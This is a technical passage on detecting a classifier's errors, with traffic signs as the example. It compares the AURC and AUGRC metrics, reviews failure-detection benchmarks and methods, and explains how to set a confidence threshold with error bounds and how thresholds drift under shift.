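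In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. If 1,000 predictions are ranked from most to least confident, moving an error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.001, while moving one from 500th to 501st lowers it by only 0.000002.

Their replacement, AUGRC, averages the last column of the table. It divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones, so each step down the ranking counts the same. In the example, moving the error lowers AUGRC from 0.16 to 0.12. On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on AUROC and the classifier's accuracy a:

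AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

AUGRC is half the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, both are wrong or a wrong one ranks above a right one. It is useful for judging methods that change the network. With an accuracy of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.90, AUGRC is 0.0034. If retraining raises accuracy to 0.98 but lowers AUROC to 0.88, AUGRC falls to 0.0026, so the system is better overall although its detector ranks errors less well.

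The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same detectors. Suppose two detectors each rank the same ten predictions from most to least trustworthy, and two of the predictions are wrong. One detector ranks the errors first and last, and the other ranks them fifth and sixth. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of 0.11, but their AURCs are 0.30 and 0.15. A car that accepts only the top four predictions would get one error with the first detector and none with the second. If it accepted the top nine, it would get one error with the first detector and two with the second.

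AURC's emphasis on confident errors can therefore be appropriate, since these are the errors that pass a strict threshold. But it also means that a few errors can change which method scores better. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC gave a better score to one method than to another that had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking. A handful of the second method's 446 errors caused this, and the images behind such confident errors were often ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A few wrong labels in a test set of traffic signs could likewise make the better method score worse.

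### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues published FD-Shifts in 2023 to test methods from several research fields on the same task of finding wrong predictions, whatever their cause. The benchmark uses six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, photographs in 13 broad categories, animals photographed by automatic cameras, and tissue samples from several hospitals.

The benchmark includes ordinary test images and several kinds of shift. In some tests, the classes stay the same but their contents change, for example because the tissue comes from a hospital not included in training. Other tests add noise or blur. In the remaining tests, some images belong to new classes, which either resemble the known ones or look very different, and every prediction on those images counts as an error.

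Jaeger and colleagues tested methods including softmax confidence and entropy, ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, and Mahalanobis distance. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly disabled units, and Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with an extra output for abstaining. They used convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT).

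No method beat softmax confidence across the whole range. The results for a ViT trained on CIFAR-100 show why a narrower test could lead to a different conclusion. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| With new but similar classes | 238 | 219 |

On ordinary images, the Mahalanobis detector's AURC was about 50% higher than that of plain confidence, but with new classes it was 8% lower. A paper that tested only new classes would therefore recommend the Mahalanobis detector, and a developer who then used it to look for misread signs would probably find fewer of them than with plain confidence.

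Traub and colleagues later reran the benchmark with 13 scores. On five of the six ordinary test sets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which three scores ranked highest. Rankings under both measures were stable when the test images were resampled 500 times, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. A small advantage in AURC alone is therefore weak evidence for a method.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can worsen the softmax baseline's ranking of predictions. Computers often store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values very close to 1. If the top logit exceeds a single competing logit by more than about 17, the confidence rounds to exactly 1. Two predictions with gaps of 18 and 25 then tie, and the detector cannot rank one above the other. These ties occur at the top of the ranking, where AURC is most sensitive. Converting the logits to 64-bit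 numbers before applying softmax keeps such predictions distinct up to a gap of about 37.

Overconfident networks are the most likely to have this rounding problem, because their growing weights widen the gaps between logits. If a comparison omits the conversion, a new detector can look better than confidence only because it avoids the rounding.

### Methods that make errors harder to find

Zhu and colleagues tested whether methods that improve calibration or OOD detection also help find errors. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two more on ImageNet, and measured how well each method separated errors from correct predictions on ordinary test images. The table gives the AUROC by failure labels for the 110-layer network.

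| Method | Intended to improve | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | – | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Focal loss | Calibration | 0.907 | 0.846 |
| Mixup | Calibration | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| Label smoothing | Calibration | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Outlier exposure | OOD detection | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| LogitNorm | OOD detection | 0.888 | 0.796 |
| Maximum logit | OOD detection | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| Energy | OOD detection | 0.847 | 0.768 |
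| ReAct | OOD detection | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| ODIN | OOD detection | 0.795 | 0.690 |

Nearly every method was worse at ranking errors than the confidence of an ordinarily trained network, although the methods worked as intended in other respects. On CIFAR-100, for example, focal loss reduced the network's ECE from 0.150 to 0.057 but also slightly lowered its AUROC. With mixup, however, a threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions let through slightly fewer errors on both datasets.

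When Zhu and colleagues applied temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on validation images, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.908 to 0.892 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.850 to 0.847 on CIFAR-100.

They attribute the harm from the calibration methods to correct predictions losing too much confidence, much as Xia and colleagues do for label smoothing. Suppose a network gives its easy, correct predictions a confidence of 0.999 and its errors 0.95. If smoothing brings both to about 0.91, average confidence may be closer to accuracy, but a threshold can no longer separate the two groups.

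Finding a classifier's errors and detecting OOD inputs call for different rules. The best rule for finding errors rejects an input when its most probable class is not probable enough. The best rule for detecting OOD inputs rejects an input that is rare among in-distribution data compared with how common it is among OOD data.

These rules can rank inputs very differently. For example, consider a problem where each input is a single number and two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. At 0, each class has a probability of 0.5, so half the predictions there are wrong. At 6, the class with mean 2 is almost certain. But inputs near 0 are about 800 times as common as inputs near 6. A rule that rejects rare inputs would therefore reject 6 long before 0, even though the prediction at 0 is far more likely to be wrong.

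The energy score often behaves like the second rule. Outlier exposure has a related problem, because training a network to separate known from unknown images does not train it to separate right from wrong predictions.

Zhu and colleagues recommend training towards flat minima, which are weights that can change a little without raising the loss much. They report that this lowered confidence on errors, kept it high on correct predictions, and improved calibration and OOD detection. Only developers who can still retrain the classifier can use this method.

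ReAct did badly in these tests, but Guérin and colleagues found that it helped detectors find errors. The results probably differ because their tests mixed ordinary errors with errors on new classes and altered images.

### Do the conclusions still hold?

For ordinary errors, newer studies largely agree with FD-Shifts. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 20 scores on a convolutional network and a ViT, with four training datasets and several training methods. For each condition, it identified the scores statistically indistinguishable from the best. Generalized entropy and softmax confidence were regularly in this top group for finding ordinary errors on both networks. The study used AUGRC as well as AURC, so this result does not depend on AURC's emphasis on confident errors.

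Under shift, the best scores depended on the network. On the convolutional network, energy and maximum logit did best when the outliers resembled the training classes, and scores based on the features caught up as the outliers became less similar. On the ViT, no family of scores dominated for similar outliers. For less similar outliers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

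The study behind these shift results compared outliers only with ordinary images that the network had classified correctly. Excluding the misclassified images avoids crediting a score for detecting errors when the task is to detect outliers, but the results do not establish which score is best for a car that encounters unknown signs and also misreads known ones.

The study also tried to predict good detectors for a new network from the geometry of its features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. A model fitted to one convolutional network produced shortlists for another without using any outliers. The best score on each shortlist came 51 to 84% closer to the best possible AUGRC than the strongest single score did. Part of that advantage comes from counting only the best score on each shortlist, which held between four and seven scores on average. The method is a sensible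 way to choose which scores to test, but those scores still need testing.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether errors can be found by checking if a prediction changes when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or brightened. Across 201 evaluations, this kind of check was worse than softmax confidence at finding errors on unaltered images in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

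They prove that a change to the image can alter the prediction only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the distance that the logits move. If the gap is 6, the logits must move by at least 4.2. The gap is already known from the original image, so the check adds information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same gap. On unaltered images they hardly did, with an AUROC of 0.515. The check helped with noisy images and adversarial attacks, but the gain on noise did not extend to other kinds of shift.

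Research on medical images also supports keeping softmax confidence as the baseline. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six datasets and found that no advanced method consistently beat softmax confidence. Better calibration or OOD detection did not necessarily mean better error detection. Kalita and Singh report that no single score dominated across settings in a later benchmark of medical images under distribution shift. This supports softmax confidence less strongly than the FD-Shifts result does, because softmax confidence did not dominate either.

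Rankings of OOD detectors on everyday photographs may not apply to specialised images. *OpenMIBOOD* tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that results from natural-image benchmarks did not carry over. Traffic signs in a car's camera images are closer to everyday photographs than tissue samples are, but the crops are small and many classes differ only in a digit, so published rankings may not hold for them either.

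*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents the strongest recent challenge to the softmax baseline. Its score, CANARY, measures how typical an image's features are of the predicted class, using variation in the features that barely affects confidence. Shin and Kim chose all the score's settings on in-distribution data. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 shift tests by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 lower. It improved most where softmax confidence was poor at separating errors from correct predictions.

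Those figures count ties as successes, so they do not mean that CANARY was clearly better almost everywhere. They do suggest that the FD-Shifts finding no longer holds for every method, and that features can reveal some errors that confidence misses. A developer whose classifier already ranks its errors well has less to gain from such a method.

### A test protocol

The following procedure is for a finished classifier and one or more candidate detectors.

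1. Set aside test images that nobody has used to train the classifier, fit the detector or choose its settings. Divide the images by physical sign, so that frames of the same sign never appear on both sides. Include a camera or region that was absent from training. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found that the better of two networks at detecting collapsed lungs became the worse one on X-rays from another site.

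2. Give every image both labels. Keep separate groups for ordinary signs, known signs in difficult conditions, and signs or objects with no correct class. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise treats finding errors and finding outliers as complementary tests of a classifier.

3. Compute softmax confidence from 64-bit logits and use it as the baseline. Add energy and at least one score based on features, since these did better on some kinds of shift. If a method retrains the network, compare it with the original network's confidence and accuracy.

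4. For each group, report accuracy, AUROC by failure labels, AUGRC and the risk-coverage curve. Also report the share of errors accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of correct predictions, and state that correct predictions are the positives. AUROC has no meaning in a group that contains only errors, such as unknown signs, so compare that group with correct predictions on ordinary signs.

5. Combine the groups in the proportions expected on the road. Suppose one detector accepts 40% of misread signs and 60% of unknown ones, while another accepts 60% and 30%. In a benchmark with 300 of each, they let through 300 and 270 errors, so the second looks better. If a month of driving brings 300 misread signs and 20 unknown ones, they let through 132 and 186.

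6. Count the errors before trusting a difference. With 30 errors, a measured share of 50% could be off by 18 percentage points in either direction. Resample whole signs instead of single frames to estimate the uncertainty, and repeat the training with different random starting weights if possible. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which trained one network once on CIFAR-10, warns that its differences between confidence, entropy and a combination of confidence and feature distance are too small to interpret.

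7. Look at the most confident errors by hand. Correct any wrong labels and compute the results again for every detector, because a few such images can change the AURC considerably.

8. Test known or suspected learning failures separately. If 270 of 300 errors are on blurred signs and 30 come from a shortcut, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on the first kind and 0.30 on the second still gets 0.885 overall. Developers can also create a failure on purpose, for example by training a copy of the classifier with deer signs only in front of trees, and then check whether the detector flags roadworks signs on wooded roads. The copy needs its own fitted detector, and the test images must include combinations of sign and background that the training images lacked.

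## Errors that the detectors cannot see

Some errors get ordinary scores from every detector based on the classifier, so no choice of score or threshold will reveal them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* how this happens with images of unknown classes. Only part of their explanation applies to learning failures, but that part covers cases where the network confidently misreads a sign it learned wrongly.

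### Why a classifier may lack the information

Training rewards a network only for learning features that separate its classes. A network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs does not need a feature for wings. If an airplane triggers a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the network may confidently classify it as a cat.

A detector that reads such a network can measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, or how clearly the logits favour one class. Neither is the probability that the image came from another distribution. The detector can therefore miss an image of an unknown class that has ordinary features and one clearly leading logit, or flag an image of a known class that has unusual features or two nearly equal logits. Li and colleagues argue that a better score cannot solve this problem, because the features may not capture the difference between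 known and unknown images.

### Unknown classes with familiar features

Their clearest example is a network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of new images from these classes. The researchers then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. A Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

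To test larger networks, Li and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers and three sets of outliers: textures, pictures of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains other classes from the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate known images from outliers. No real detector can train on the outliers it will have to detect, but even with this advantage, the linear classifiers could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from known images.

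They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better. But fitting a detector without outliers is much harder, so in practice such a detector is unlikely to do as well as the linear classifier.

Much of the Mahalanobis detector's error arose because it gave too much weight to irrelevant differences in the features, even though the features also contained useful ones. When the researchers used the outliers to choose which directions in the features to keep, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding the other outliers. Developers who don't know which outliers to expect therefore can't choose the directions in advance.

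### Two kinds of uncertainty

Scores based on the logits have a related problem, because they measure uncertainty about which known class is correct. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it images of dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

They also tested 14 ImageNet networks on the three sets of outliers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, plain confidence also accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average. Maximum logit, energy and entropy each accepted more than 60%.

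The opposite mistake occurred on known images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is valid, and the networks were less certain about these photographs than about others. Although these photographs came from the same distribution as the training images, the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### Larger models, ensembles and training on outliers

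These errors fell slowly as models grew larger. With confidence alone as the detection score, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD, and the largest model tested, a vision transformer pre-trained on a very large image collection, accepted 56%. Even with the largest model's features, the linear classifier trained on outliers fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC, and the best real detector did worse.

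The newer benchmark by Rozumnyi and colleagues includes DINOv3-7B, a later model pre-trained on about 1.7 billion images. With its best detector, DINOv3-7B accepted 64% of outliers, compared with 80% for a ResNet-50 with its best detector. These outliers are unusually hard because ImageNet's original annotators mistook every one of them for a known class. Another network in the benchmark, with the best detector for each set, accepted these outliers 3.8 times as often as those in an older benchmark. Larger models may therefore work well on easier outliers.

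Ensembles are meant to capture a different uncertainty, about which weights are right given limited training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while unknown classes still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian approximation that puts a probability distribution over the last layer's weights. As they added training data, detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single set of weights. They did not run this experiment on ensembles of separately trained networks. The objection is also weaker for a rare sign with 200 training images, because several networks may still disagree about it.

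Training on outliers helped with most sets of new classes but not with handwritten digits, which looked very different from the training outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy by over 10% on known classes under covariate shift, such as images with noise or blur. A car using such a network could detect advertisements better but misread more signs in fog.

An extra class for "anything else" worked only for outliers similar to those in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

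Estimating how common an image is does not solve the problem either. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, divided into ten cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would rate every dog as 100 times rarer than a cat, and that rating is useless for finding other animals.

### What carries over to learning failures

The detector should measure uncertainty about the class when a known sign is ambiguous. If a classifier gives "30" and "80" nearly equal logits because it never learned to read the digits, its prediction is likely to be wrong, and the car should not rely on it even though the sign came from the training distribution. An alarm on such a sign is useful, whereas alarms on the ImageNet photographs with several valid labels are false alarms for someone looking for unknown classes.

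*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) provides some evidence that many errors do get suspicious scores. The researchers trained 396 classifiers, most of them on partly wrong labels, and applied 20 detectors to each. Most detectors were poor at distinguishing misclassified images of known classes from outliers. The researchers consider this a limitation, but it matters less to a developer who wants to catch both kinds of image.

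The objection does apply to a road sign that the network learned wrongly. Such a sign can have familiar features, and the network can still misclassify it with high confidence. The deer and roadworks signs from the earlier sections show how this can happen.

### A misread sign that passes every check

In training, deer signs always had trees behind them and roadworks signs always had buildings. Suppose the network's last hidden layer kept only the background feature, which averages 2 for deer signs and −2 for roadworks signs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. The logit for "deer" is 1.5 times this feature, and the logit for "roadworks" is −1.5 times it.

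The car now passes a roadworks sign on a wooded road, and the feature is 1.9. The logits are 2.85 and −2.85, so the classifier wrongly predicts "deer". The table compares the detectors' scores for this sign with thresholds that would accept 95% of ordinary signs if the feature were normally distributed.

| Detector | Type | Score of the misread sign | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Filter | 0.997 | 0.972 | Accepted |
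| Energy | Filter | 2.85 | 1.80 | Accepted |
| Mahalanobis | Wrapper | −0.04 | −3.84 | Accepted |

None of the scores is close to its threshold. Temperature scaling would not help, because it would lower the classifier's confidence on real deer signs just as much.

In the earlier version of this example, the last layer also kept a feature for the symbol, so the Mahalanobis detector probably would have flagged the sign. Detection therefore depends on whether the signals the detector uses still contain any information about the right answer.

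Shin and Kim explain why confidence can miss such a trace. To a first approximation, confidence responds to small changes in an image's features along only one direction, so in a network with 768 features, the other 767 directions have no effect on it. But most feature distances add little information, because they mainly measure how well the classes are separated, which confidence already reflects. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images raised the AUROC of a feature score by 5.6 percentage points when Shin and Kim used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

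Their detector, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th nearest training image, counting only images that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class. In two versions of the same vision transformer, this improved AUROC by only 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points. The gains were larger on natural shifts, such as drawings of familiar objects.

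Adding a feature distance can also make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, a network had a mean confidence of 98.1% but an accuracy of 92.4%, and it most often mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats. Combining confidence with a feature distance made these and other errors harder to detect. One possible reason is that a cat mistaken for a dog has features close to those of real dogs.

### Labels can reveal what distances miss

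Features may contain useful information that no distance reveals. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a test on scanned documents that used memos as outliers, although the network had been trained on memos and the detector fitted to them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, so it usually rated memos as more familiar than the other documents. A linear classifier trained with labels for both groups separated them perfectly. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911.

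The detector worked correctly, because memos were familiar. Similarly, if the training set contains many mislabeled pictures of a sign, a detector fitted to those pictures will rate the sign as familiar.

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) found a similar gap in a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The researchers divided pairs of photographs into four groups by the model's confidence. The failure rate was 64% in the least confident group and 6% in the most confident. But within each group, confidence hardly separated failures from successes, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.64. A probe, which is a small model trained on the larger model's features, reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The result may not hold for a sign classifier, but it is a good reason to try an error predictor when developers have enough labelled errors.

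### Labelled audits by subgroup

A labelled audit does not depend on the classifier's signals at all, because it compares predictions with the right answers. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error slice as a coherent group of inputs on which a model consistently does worse. To find one, developers compare the error rate for images of a class that share some attribute with the rate for images of the same class that lack it:

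error rate(class, attribute) ≫ error rate(class, no attribute)

For roadworks signs, the attribute could be trees in the background. Suppose the classifier misreads 90% of roadworks signs in front of trees and 2% of the others. If only one sign in 2,000 is a roadworks sign in front of trees, a random sample of 10,000 images contains about five of them, and they raise the overall error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. If developers deliberately collect 50 such images, they can expect about 45 errors, instead of the one they would expect at the 2% rate.

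Knowing which attributes to record is difficult. *CB-SLICE* (2026) presents a method that groups errors automatically and describes each group with simple concepts. In a set of bird pictures, it found that a model had classified some land birds in front of water as water birds. Both the water and the absence of forest contributed to these errors. In another dataset, where a model adds two handwritten digits, the method found a fault that nobody had labelled. The model often gave the sum of 0 and 2 as 0 because it misread the 2.

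Such methods can group only the errors in the labelled images. If none of these images shows a roadworks sign in front of trees, the audit cannot find the classifier's errors on such scenes.

### A separately trained encoder

One way to recover details that the classifier discarded is a separately trained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, used this idea to check models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. By default, they took 16 labelled images per class, passed them through a second encoder and averaged the results into a prototype for each class. For a new image, they compared the second encoder's output with the prototype of the predicted class:

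score = confidence + similarity to the predicted class's prototype

A misread sign with confidence 0.97 and similarity 0.30 would score 1.27, while a correctly read sign with confidence 0.90 and similarity 0.80 would score 1.70. The misread sign would rank lower despite its higher confidence.

Across 17 datasets, the method raised AUROC by up to 9.14 percentage points over existing scores. The improvement could be smaller for a traffic-sign classifier. CLIP had not been trained specifically on the classes in these tests, so the labelled images provided knowledge that a sign classifier already has.

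For 43 signs, the method needs 688 labelled images. The images should show each sign against varied backgrounds, or the prototypes could reflect the same shortcut as the classifier. Developers should also check that the encoder can tell apart signs that differ only in a digit, since an encoder trained on everyday photographs may not.

### Small changes to the image

Kalita and Singh tested a consistency check that makes six small changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation, mild blur and compression, and measures the share of altered versions that keep the same prediction. The check was worse than plain confidence on unaltered images, and it did not help with confident errors either. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, it separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The gap between the top two logits reached 0.773.

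For example, the misread roadworks sign has a logit gap of 5.7, so by Kalita and Singh's inequality the logits would have to move by at least 4.0 to change the prediction. Rotating the picture by two degrees would barely move the trees, and the classifier would probably still predict "deer".

They also produced stable errors on purpose. When they kept only 2% of the training images for birds and cats, the classifier recognised 9% of new birds and cats. Yet on average 82% of the altered versions kept the same prediction, compared with 87% when the classifier was trained on all the images.

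This fault arose partly because the two classes were rare in training but not in the test. Kalita and Singh corrected for the difference by adding to each logit the logarithm of the ratio of the class's test frequency to its training frequency. On retinal scans with a similar mismatch, the networks then recognised 53% of the cases of one rare condition, up from 14%. The correction would not help with a sign that is equally rare in training and on the road.

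Small changes to the image added information when noise had inflated the confidence. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average, and Kalita and Singh's combined consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. Blur was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the logit gap. It removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

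The researchers had to train a model to combine this information with confidence, and how much the model helped depended on the training examples. The table shows how much the consistency measures improved AUROC on noisy images.

| Labelled images used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
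| Unaltered images only | 0.009 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |

A developer who expects a noisy camera at night should therefore collect and label noisy night images before relying on such a check.

The check also detected many adversarial attacks, which make the classifier very confident in the wrong class. An attacker who knew about the check could reduce its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09 by making the altered versions agree as well. But this restriction also reduced the share of attacks that changed the prediction from 98% to 6%.

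Averaging the confidence over several versions of an image may be more useful than counting how often the prediction changes. Averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted versions raised the AUROC for detecting errors on unaltered images from 0.920 to 0.939 in one group of networks, but made no difference in another. Mirrored versions are unsuitable for traffic signs, because mirroring can turn a left arrow into a right one.

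None of these consistency scores revealed underconfidence. Kalita and Singh trained one classifier's last layer for only 50 steps, which gave it an accuracy of 0.793 and a mean confidence of 0.255. Its consistency score was 0.945, almost the same as the fully trained version's 0.955. The underconfidence was obvious only from comparing confidence with accuracy on labelled images.

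## Setting the threshold and tracing alarms to their causes

A detector scores each prediction, and developers must choose the score below which the car stops relying on a prediction. They can set this threshold using labelled held-out images, either to meet a target error rate or to balance the harm from missed errors against the harm from false alarms. Once the detector is in use, labelling some of the images it flags helps developers find out what the classifier failed to learn.

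### Starting from a target error rate

Suppose at most 1% of accepted predictions may be wrong. The simplest method is to sort the held-out predictions by score and lower the threshold until 1% of the accepted ones are wrong. But that 1% is only an estimate of the true error rate, and developers who try many thresholds tend to pick one where the estimate is too low by chance.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead compare the target with an upper bound on the true error rate. If a threshold accepts n held-out predictions and k of them are wrong, the bound is the value of b that solves

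Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j predictions out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b, and δ is the allowed risk that the bound is too low. With 10 errors in 1,000 accepted predictions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.7%, so this threshold doesn't meet the 1% target. Even with no errors, the bound doesn't fall to 1% until there are 299 accepted predictions.

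Geifman and El-Yaniv find the threshold by binary search and divide δ by the number of thresholds they test. They tried this with δ = 0.001 on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 images to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to test it.

| Target error rate | Error rate on test images | Predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |

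A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate, so *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) scans a range of thresholds and computes the bound for each. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a threshold chosen in advance and lowers it step by step until the bound exceeds the target. Because it stops at the first threshold that fails, it doesn't need to divide δ among the thresholds.

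A separate guarantee for each type of sign takes far more labels. Priye and colleagues give an example with a target error rate of 10%, a true rate of 5% and δ = 0.05. For an 80% chance of meeting the target, a single group needs 179 accepted and labelled predictions. Fifty groups that share the same δ need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, just below the target, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

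Developers can pool similar signs to get enough labels, although a pooled guarantee can hide a failure on one sign. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, the best pooling raised the share of predictions the system could accept with a guarantee by 16 percentage points compared with pooling into groups of similar size. But finding the best pooling required the true error rates, and with estimated rates the gain was only half a percentage point.

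### Starting from costs

If a missed error costs M and a false alarm costs F, accepting a prediction costs P(wrong) · M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − P(wrong)) · F. Flagging is cheaper when

P(wrong) > F / (F + M)

If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should flag every prediction with more than a 4.8% chance of being wrong. For a calibrated classifier, that means a confidence below 0.952. An overconfident classifier would let through some predictions that should be flagged. If the score is not a calibrated probability, developers can test each threshold on held-out images, count each missed error as 20 false alarms, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

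Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a target error rate because meaningful costs are often hard to set, as in deciding when to disengage an autopilot. A rough range for the ratio of the two costs may still rule out some thresholds.

### What happens to 10,000 predictions

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions and 400 are wrong. The threshold accepts 95% of the correct predictions and flags half of the errors.

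| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,120 | 480 | 9,600 |
| Wrong | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 9,320 | 680 | 10,000 |

The error rate falls from 4% among all predictions to 2.1% among accepted ones. But 480 of the 680 alarms are false. The classifier makes 24 correct predictions for every error, so flagging even a small share of the correct ones produces more false alarms than detected errors. The detector is worth using if a missed error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

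A driver would have less reason to trust each alarm if the classifier were more accurate. If only 100 of the 10,000 predictions were wrong and the detector worked equally well, it would give 495 false alarms and 50 true ones, so 91% of alarms would be false, compared with 71% before.

### When one sign is underconfident

A calibration problem with one class may also cause many of the 480 false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the predictions are for one warning sign. The classifier gets 970 of them right but is underconfident about this sign, so the detector flags 388 of the 970. The other signs account for only 92 false alarms among 8,630 correct predictions. The threshold still accepts 95% of correct predictions overall, but only 60% for the warning sign and 99% for the others.

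Lowering the threshold for every sign would reduce these false alarms but also let through more errors on the other signs. Correcting the warning sign's confidence or giving it its own threshold is better. If the detector then flags only 1% of correct warning-sign predictions, false alarms fall to about 100 in total. The developers could raise the general threshold until the total returns to 480, which would probably catch more errors. Any separate threshold must depend on the predicted sign.

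A single threshold can also lower accuracy for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that rejecting uncertain predictions can widen the accuracy gap between groups even while average accuracy improves. Rejection could still work well for models that are equally accurate on all groups before any predictions are rejected.

### Why a threshold drifts

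A threshold can stop meeting its target even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose fog raises the share of wrong predictions from 4% to 12%, and the detector still flags half of the errors and 5% of the correct predictions. The error rate among accepted predictions then rises from 2.1% to 6.7%. In practice, fog would probably change the detector's scores too.

Priye and colleagues measured this drift in a system that sorts users' requests by intent and should reject requests outside its scope. They set its threshold so that at least 90% of accepted predictions would be correct. When they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, only 75% of accepted predictions were correct. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mixture raised this to 94%, but the system then accepted only 46% of requests.

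Reweighting cannot help if the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed, as when a country gives an existing sign a new meaning. In the researchers' mildest test of this kind, 2,000 checks detected the change only 11% of the time. After a larger change, fresh labels restored accuracy, but the system accepted only about half as many requests. After an even larger change, the recalibrated system accepted no requests.

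*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends two routine checks. Developers can recompute the threshold on many random resamples of the held-out data to see how much it varies. They can also run a statistical test that compares the features of recent images with those of the training images. This test could detect fog because fog changes the features, but it could not detect a change in what a sign means if the sign looks the same.

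A threshold that works in more than one condition may be safer. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which tested decision systems built on language models, compared thresholds fitted to ordinary data with thresholds fitted to data that imitated a shift. The stricter of the two led to the fewest violations of the target error rate. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment and say it needs confirmation. They also recommend reporting how many predictions a system accepts, because a system that rejects everything never violates its target.

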